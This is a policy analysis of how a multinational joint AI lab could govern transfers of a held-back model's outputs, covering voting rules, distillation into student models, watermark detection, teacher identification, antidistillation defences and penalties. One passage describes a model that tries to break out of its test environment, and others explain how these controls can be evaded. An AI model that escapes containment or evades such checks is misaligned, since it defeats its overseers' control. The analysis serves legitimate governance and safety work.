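This objection defeats a rule covering every output, but a rule covering only training data and student models could survive it. The narrower rule still has a problem, because safety evidence can also be training data. Suppose a safety institute asks for 50,000 transcripts of the held-back model working on a computer, to find out when it deletes files. The institute needs those transcripts, but someone could also use them to train a student model.

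The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors examine a developer's training data under supervision, with a log of what they open and protections against copying, but not take any of it out of the building. A joint lab could require only a simple majority to let the safety institute read the transcripts on those terms, and keep the stricter vote for sending a copy.

Some cases will be harder to split. The draft divides restricted research into work that governments monitor and work that they ban, and leaves a technical body to adjust the boundary. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which examines how to check compliance with the ban, takes no position on where that boundary should be, but it notes that some organisations are more likely to do banned research because their legitimate work resembles it. A lab that studies a held-back model by generating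 thousands of answers from it would be a clear example.

### Delay and bargaining

If the held-back model designs a promising drug, each month of voting delays chemists' tests by a month. Delaying a useful theorem also does harm, though less urgently. Since finished results like these transfer so little of the model's ability, this is a good argument for letting a simple majority decide on them, as long as they aren't dangerous in themselves. Even the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, which is far more restrictive than MacAskill's, encourages work on drug discovery and medical diagnosis that doesn't advance general abilities. But a medical file isn't necessarily harmless, because ten thousand worked diagnoses could help doctors and also teach a student model to reason.

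Delay can also hurt governments that have a good reason to want a student model. *Ontology-Amplified Distillation and Contextuality Auditing for Sovereign Enterprise Language Models* (Tuan, 2026) describes Vietnamese financial firms that are not allowed to send customer records to a foreign company's model. Hosted access doesn't meet their needs because they need a model that runs on their own machines.

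Tuan trained a 27-billion-parameter student model, mainly on 451 answers that cost $2.98 to generate with GPT-5 and its smaller version. On 40 Vietnamese finance tasks, the student used at least one expected term in 36 answers, the same number as GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting. The test was easy and didn't check whether the answers were correct, and Tuan co-founded the company that would sell the technology. Still, requiring a stricter vote for all student models would delay modest ones like this along with the dangerous ones.

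Bargaining is a more serious problem. Any four founders can block a deployment, so they could withhold their consent until the others gave them something unrelated, such as a data centre. The more decisions need their consent, the more often they can do this. The damage would be limited with three requests a year, but with three hundred a determined minority could hold up the lab's work almost every working day.

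A narrow definition also creates leverage, but gives it to the United States, which could send traces to governments that support it in other votes and refuse them to those that don't. The founders can therefore choose who gets to bargain and how often, but they can't prevent bargaining altogether.

For urgent results, a joint lab could copy Intelsat's rule and require fewer votes after sixty days without agreement. The rule would work poorly for training data, because a majority could wait sixty days and then release a file that cannot be retrieved.

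### Handing data to another team in the lab

Suppose the held-back model generates its 800,000 traces for the team building the lab's next model, and nothing leaves the lab. A year later, the new model, which has learned much of what the old one could do, comes before the board for approval.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that developers' legal duties mostly begin when they release a system to outsiders, although their internal choices determine what they can release later. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Stix and colleagues on governing internal use, notes that other experts have called it a potential legal loophole. It also argues that some existing frameworks could in theory extend to internal use. Neither argument is specifically about voting on training data, but together they suggest one:

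1. Training data can pass a held-back model's abilities and faults to its successor.
2. By the time the board votes on the successor, the lab has spent the money and members are waiting for the model.
3. A vote on the data would come early enough to prevent the problem.
4. The hand-over should therefore need the stricter vote.

One argument against requiring the stricter vote for transfers is that the successor still needs that vote before anyone outside can use it, so the smaller members keep their veto. Labs also routinely use one model to train another, and an early vote on every such step would give the board control of daily research. The board could then block a repair if the engineers wanted the traces to train a version without the fault.

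I think a simple majority is enough here, provided that members learn which models supplied the successor's training data before they vote on it.

An exception applies when running the model is itself dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that thieves could steal the weights of an internally used model, its developers could misuse it, or it could escape their control. If the lab paused a model because it tries to break out of its test environment, having it write 800,000 traces would give it 800,000 more chances to break out, regardless of who received the file.

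### Microsoft's objection to outside teachers

Microsoft also treats its own models differently from other companies' models. Microsoft AI's (2026) report on its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 adopts the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, the company did not distill from third-party models because a model that imitates a teacher is tied to the teacher's design choices and struggles to adapt to new situations.

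Tuan replies that Microsoft objects to depending on someone else's teacher model, not to distillation itself, since its report also describes using self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs or those of an earlier version. Tuan accepts that student models may be harder to steer, but hasn't yet tested whether the Vietnamese student model declines questions outside its field.

Microsoft's argument is about the quality of the resulting model, not who should approve a transfer, but it gives some support to treating hand-overs within a joint lab more leniently. The lab's engineers can find out which design choices a student model might inherit and can change the teacher model, while a government with only a file of traces can't do either.

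A joint lab's boundary is less clear than a company's, however, because some of its engineers may be on loan from member governments. If they can copy the traces to their ministries' computers, the lab has made an external transfer, whatever it calls the project.

### Data for one member government

The government that wants the traces can argue that it should not need the same permission as an outsider, because it helped pay for the model, has a seat on the board and partly owns what it is asking for.

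The other owners lose control of the file once it is on that government's computers. They can't see what models it is used to train or who else receives a copy. Governments also have resources that the lab can't use in its tests. Goemans and colleagues mention undisclosed software flaws, data on non-public pathogens and classified weapons expertise, any of which could make a model more dangerous. They admit that secrecy makes the effect very hard to estimate. The government could also combine its secrets with an existing open model, so the traces matter only to the extent that they produce a better model.

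Comparing the traces with hosted access makes a stronger case for the stricter vote. Letting the government query the held-back model would be deployment, so six founders would have to agree. It would be odd to require fewer votes to hand over a file of traces that could transfer much of the same ability and that nobody could take back.

Offering the file to all nine founders would stop the United States from using it to reward its friends. But it would also create nine copies to protect from theft, so the stricter vote would still be needed.

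### A student weaker than public models

If the engineers' student model is worse than open models that anyone can download, releasing it would add little to what people can already do, and the founders could reasonably leave the decision to a simple majority. This is a better reason for an exception than passing a safety test, which shows only that the testers found no danger. MacAskill's draft makes no exception for weak models, so the founders would have to add one.

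The comparison has to cover each dangerous ability separately, because a student with a low average score could still be the best available model at one of them. Every model also has to get the same tools and computing time. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Even a weak student could have inherited unwanted behaviors from its teacher, so the lab would need to test for those too.

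A student model's weakness is little evidence about its training data, because the student may have been too small to learn from the held-back model, and anyone who receives the same traces could train a larger one. A simple majority might therefore be enough for the engineers to publish their student, while sharing the traces used to train it would still need the consent of six governments.

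## What test could sort these transfers, and could anyone check compliance?

The founders need a rule that staff can apply before a file leaves the lab and that other members can check afterwards. They could sort transfers by form, by purpose, by measured effect, or by who receives them and whether they can be recalled. No treaty or law appears to use any of these tests to classify a held-back model's outputs, so the conclusions below come from applying each test to the invented case.

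### Form

A form test would list what needs the stricter vote, such as model weights and training data, and leave ordinary text to a simple majority. Staff could apply it in minutes, without guessing what the recipient intends. It clearly covers the engineers' student model, because releasing that model means releasing weights.

Such a list can leave gaps because any text becomes training data once someone trains on it. If the list named "reasoning traces", the lab could send summaries instead. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that student models still gained some capability when trained on the summaries that commercial models show in place of their full reasoning. The list would also miss the scores a held-back model gives another model's answers, unless the founders thought to include them.

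The list would work better if it covered any large collection of outputs, whatever the format, and added up releases over time. Otherwise a lab could publish 300 proofs a month, or 3,600 a year, without any single release looking like a training set.

### Purpose

A purpose test sorts transfers by whether the recipient will train a model on them or use them directly. It covers the government's request, because the government says it wants to train a model. It also treats a file of traces and a live connection to a held-back judge alike. But it gives an odd result for the engineers' student model, because people would use that model directly and a rule aimed only at training would allow the transfer.

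A government's purpose can also change after the vote. It might ask for traces to study how the model reasons, then train a model on them two years later under a different minister. The founders could instead make the stated purpose a condition of the transfer, with a penalty for breaking it, but someone would have to find out that the government had trained on the traces.

### Measured effect

An effect test would measure the share of the gap that a student closes, as in the distillation experiments. This share is the student's gain over a baseline divided by the teacher's lead over the same baseline. Here the student is the recipient's model after training on the transfer, and the teacher is the held-back model. The baseline could be the current score of the government's model, or its score after training on the best open model's traces.

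The scores below are made up, and assume that the traces cover four kinds of task.

| Task | Government's model today | After an open model's traces | After the held-back model's traces | Held-back model | Share closed from today's model | Share closed from the open-trace student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 30 | 75 | 80 | 90 | 83% | 33% |
| Science questions | 50 | 60 | 66 | 80 | 53% | 30% |
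| Long computer tasks | 5 | 10 | 14 | 60 | 16% | 8% |
| Finding software flaws | 10 | 15 | 40 | 50 | 75% | 71% |

Suppose the founders require the stricter vote at 50%. The traces cross that line on three tasks when measured from the government's present model, but only on finding software flaws when measured from the open-trace student. The open-trace baseline is fairer because it leaves out gains the government could have made anyway. If the board averaged the four scores first, the share from that baseline would be 33%, and the result for software flaws would no longer trigger the stricter vote.

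The share is also unreliable when the teacher's lead is small. On a 30-problem test such as AIME, each problem is worth 3.3 points. The held-back model leads the open-trace student by 15 points in maths, so one more correct answer would raise the share by 22 percentage points.

Models may also have memorised published tests. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) cites a study of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model for one of DeepSeek's distilled students. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the base model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word. The student showed almost no such recall, but it may still have benefited from the memorisation. Memorised answers could inflate the baseline, the student's score or both, so the lab should write new problems.

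A government could also split its request. Say its model's maths score rises from 30 to 55 with the first file, to 70 with the second and to 79 with the third. If the baseline resets each time, the files close 42%, 43% and 45% of the remaining gap, and none reaches 50%. Together they close 82% of the original gap. The baseline therefore has to stay at the score from before the first transfer.

The lab would measure all this on trial students before the vote. At the rental price assumed earlier, training one 32-billion-parameter student on all 800,000 traces costs about $3,200, so the lab could afford several. It should start from the strongest open model the government could run, since the government might offer a weak one for the trial and train a better one later. The lab also needs to train the students skilfully. When Allouah and colleagues gave more weight to the most useful examples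 in training, students' accuracy was about 50% higher than with ordinary training. Those examples came from teachers whose outputs were defended against distillation, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary traces.

### Recipient and recall

The last test sorts transfers by who will receive them and whether the lab can take them back. The traces and the student's weights would count as deployment, since copies of both are permanent. But the proofs would count too, because nobody can withdraw a published theorem. Hosted access would be less likely to count, because the lab can switch it off, even though most people would call it deployment.

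Judging the recipient separately helps only while the file stays with that recipient. A member with good security might pass the traces to a contractor with poor security, or to a government the board had refused.

The table applies the tests to the three requests, using the made-up scores above, a 50% line for each dangerous ability, and the open-trace baseline.

| Test | 300 published proofs | 800,000 traces for a member government | Release of the student's weights |
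|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Simple majority | Stricter vote if the list covers large collections of outputs | Stricter vote |
| Purpose | Simple majority | Stricter vote | Simple majority, unless the rule also covers models for direct use |
| Measured effect | Simple majority, if trial students gain little from them | Stricter vote, because of software flaws | Depends on the student's own scores |
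| Recipient and recall | Stricter vote | Stricter vote | Stricter vote |

The tests give different results for the proofs because the recall test measures whether a transfer is permanent, not how much ability it transfers. They give different results for the student model because it is finished, so a rule about training data does not cover it, and because it may be no better than models anyone can download.

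The most workable rule would consider both what is being transferred and what it would add to existing capabilities. Weights and large collections of outputs would need the stricter vote by default, but a simple majority would be enough if tests showed that the transfer added almost nothing to what open models already offer. Under that rule, a simple majority could approve publishing the proofs, unless one was dangerous in itself. The traces would need the stricter vote, and so would the student unless it was weaker than public models at every dangerous task.

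If a simple majority decided whether a transfer qualifies for the exception, the United States could grant the exception alone. Any founder should therefore be able to demand that its own experts repeat the tests.

### What the lab's records could show

Checking compliance would start with a ledger that lists, for each batch of outputs, the model that generated it, the number of tokens, who requested it and who received it.

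Total computing use would be a poor substitute. On the earlier assumptions, writing the 800,000 traces would take about 11,000 chip-hours, which a lab with 100,000 chips could complete in under seven minutes. Inspectors who saw only the lab's total chip use could easily miss it.

Recipients would keep records too. A government could log every model that wrote, graded or filtered its training data, and inspectors could compare that log with the lab's ledger. But a government that wanted to hide a student model could leave it out of the log.

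*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling how people run AI models. Fifteen rely on technology that companies already use commercially. It rates none as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second rater who checked seven agreed exactly on five. Even so, the finding is a problem for a joint lab, because the host country could be that state. The smaller members would need their own staff inside the lab to know that the ledger was complete.

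### Watermarks that pass to a student

A language model normally picks each token partly at random. A watermark replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can check whether the choices fit it. Meta's version, which Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe in *TextSeal*, builds on this rule:

$$x_t = \arg\max_v \; R_v^{\,1/p_v}$$

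The model's probability for token $v$ is $p_v$, and the key assigns that token a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. The model writes the token with the highest value of $R_v^{1/p_v}$. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%, and the key assigns them 0.5 and 0.7. The results are 0.31 and 0.41, so the model writes "grey". Over many contexts with these probabilities, it would still write "overcast" 60% of the time. But the tokens it writes tend to have high values of $R_v$, and this tendency becomes measurable over a long text.

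Watermarks have little effect on ordinary users. In 6,000 side-by-side comparisons across five languages, people saw no difference in quality between text with and without TextSeal's watermark.

A student model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark's pattern. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Sander and colleagues, introduced this idea and called the trace in the student "radioactivity". The paper reports that text without a watermark was much harder to trace in realistic conditions. A thesis that includes the work, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), reports confident detection when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. A signal that strong had less than a one in 100,000 chance of arising at random.

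Later tests were less encouraging about small amounts. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) looked for traces in 1,200 student models using only the students' output. They measured how that output would change a separate small model, then compared the change with the effect of the teacher's text under the real key and 999 decoy keys. They treated a closest match with the real key as evidence of distillation.

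At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the new method detected 79% of student models when the watermark's choices depended on the shortest stretch of preceding text, and 45% when they depended on the longest. The 2024 method detected 29% and 1.3% of the same models. The new method did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training traces were watermarked. It also worked poorly outside the subject of those traces. At a false-alarm rate of 1% and with the longest stretch of text, it detected 83% of one group of student models trained on maths when they solved similar problems, but only 4% when they wrote code.

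Chang and colleagues say that their method mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, which would be the least worrying ones to miss. But there are exceptions, such as students built on the Qwen3-8B base model, which solved 87% of a set of school maths problems. The method caught only 24% of these students at the strictest setting.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how many models the board checks. Suppose it audits 200 outside models, two of which learned from leaked traces. With the longest stretch of text and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the method detects 80% of such models, so the board should expect one or two correct detections and about ten false accusations. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, it should expect about one correct detection and probably no false accusations. A joint lab that meant to accuse a government would need the stricter rate, and would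 miss about half the models that learned from the traces.

Anthropic already watermarks Claude's text to comply with the EU AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the mark is sparser in code and factual passages, where the model has fewer free choices. It would also be sparser in formalised proofs, where most symbols have to be exact. Claude's watermark doesn't identify the user, but a joint lab could use a different key for each recipient, so that a leaked file would show which government had received it.

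The founders would also have to agree on who can run the detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* limits text detection to groups such as regulators, independent researchers and companies that have their own duty to check for marks. If only the host country could use a joint lab's detector, the other members would have to trust that country's account of the results.

Researchers are also designing marks for student models to learn. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) reports stronger detection than earlier watermarks for the same loss of quality in maths, dialogue and code.

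### Identifying a teacher without a watermark

Some student models can be traced to their teachers without any deliberate mark. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a student's teacher from a short list. Shared phrases were an unreliable clue, but students reproduced their teachers' grammatical patterns, such as common sequences of nouns, verbs and adjectives.

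Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got better results by comparing a student with an earlier version of the same model. For each candidate teacher, they measured how much better the student had become at predicting that teacher's text:

$$f = \ell_{\text{earlier}} - \ell_{\text{student}}$$

Here $\ell$ is a model's average loss per token on the candidate's text. If training cut the loss from 1.0 to 0.6 on one candidate's text but only from 1.0 to 0.9 on another's, the first candidate is more likely to be the teacher.

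The method identified the teacher model for all 19 students that the researchers had trained themselves, as long as the true teacher was on the list of candidates. It also identified DeepSeek-R1, from a list of ten candidates, as the teacher of seven public students. In one test, 32 training examples were enough. But the method failed every time the researchers had only R1's final answers without its reasoning.

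Identifying the most likely teacher model is easier than deciding whether distillation happened at all. To detect distillation, Rawat and colleagues set a threshold using student models whose history they knew. They measured false alarms by removing the true teacher from the list of candidates and checking whether the method wrongly picked another model.

| Teacher | Students detected | False alarms when the threshold had used this teacher's other students | False alarms when it had not |
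|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

A joint lab should get results closer to the middle columns than to the last one, because it has the held-back model's reasoning and could use the trial students from the effect test to set the threshold. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, used trial models this way, training some with the teacher's traces and some without. They detected every student with a false-alarm rate of 2%, but tested only one teacher and one family of students.

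These experiments are small, and no false alarms in 19 tries is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. Rawat and colleagues tested students that had learned from one teacher in their last stage of training, but developers now combine several teachers over several stages. Their method also needs the student's token probabilities and an earlier version of the model, and a government could refuse to provide either.

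### Making outputs harder to learn from

Developers can also alter a model's outputs so that student models learn less from them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) steers a teacher model towards tokens that are still likely but should make a student worse. The teacher could keep 70% accuracy on a test while its students ended up worse than if they had never trained on its answers.

This protection makes the teacher model's answers worse for its users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) shows the method producing broken fragments and reasoning that switches between languages. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that on school maths problems, student models lost about 40% of their accuracy when the teacher lost 20% of its own. They also found that cleaning the data before training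 restored a significant part of the students' accuracy, so a defence that looks strong may do little against a recipient who cleans the data first.

Other designs try to keep the reasoning readable. Allouah and colleagues built a defence that produced clearer reasoning. On one test, it took 1.6 times as long as the undefended teacher, compared with 2.9 times for the strongest existing method. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the reasoning but keeps its content for human readers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) found that rewritten traces also harmed student models that were already fairly capable.

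A joint lab might use these defences for hosted access. They would make no sense for the 800,000 traces, which the government wants because they are good teaching material. They could also damage safety research, because an institute trying to learn why the held-back model deletes files needs to see the model's actual reasoning, not a version altered to mislead a student model.

### If nobody can identify the teacher

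Detection matters partly because it makes penalties credible. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, model a company whose rival can train on its outputs. The more the rival takes, the more likely it is to be caught, fined and forced out of the market. They prove that a large enough but finite fine stops distillation completely.

A simplified version shows how much the detection rate matters. Let $V$ be what the student is worth to the rival and $d$ the chance of getting caught. If the outputs themselves cost nothing, distillation doesn't pay once the fine $S$ satisfies:

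$$S > V \times \frac{1-d}{d}$$

At the watermark study's 45% detection rate, the fine has to exceed 1.2 times the student's value, and at 1.3% it has to exceed 76 times that value. A joint lab would also struggle to impose the penalty. It could suspend a government's votes or hosted access, but it couldn't force the government to delete a model.

When detection is unreliable, the company in the model can release a smaller version of its own product and undercut the rival. This can be better for users than fines, which leave the company free to charge monopoly prices. A joint lab that did the same would be releasing the engineers' student. That might protect the lab's income, but it wouldn't help if the board had held the teacher back because it was dangerous.

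The purpose test fails if nobody can identify a student's teacher, because a government could promise not to train on a file and then do so unnoticed. Limits on recipients would also be unenforceable in that case, because the other members couldn't tell who had passed the file on. The form test would still work, because staff can see what a file contains before it leaves. The effect test would too, as long as the lab runs it before the vote, on trial students whose teacher it knows. Only security inside the lab can stop someone from copying a file out without asking the board.
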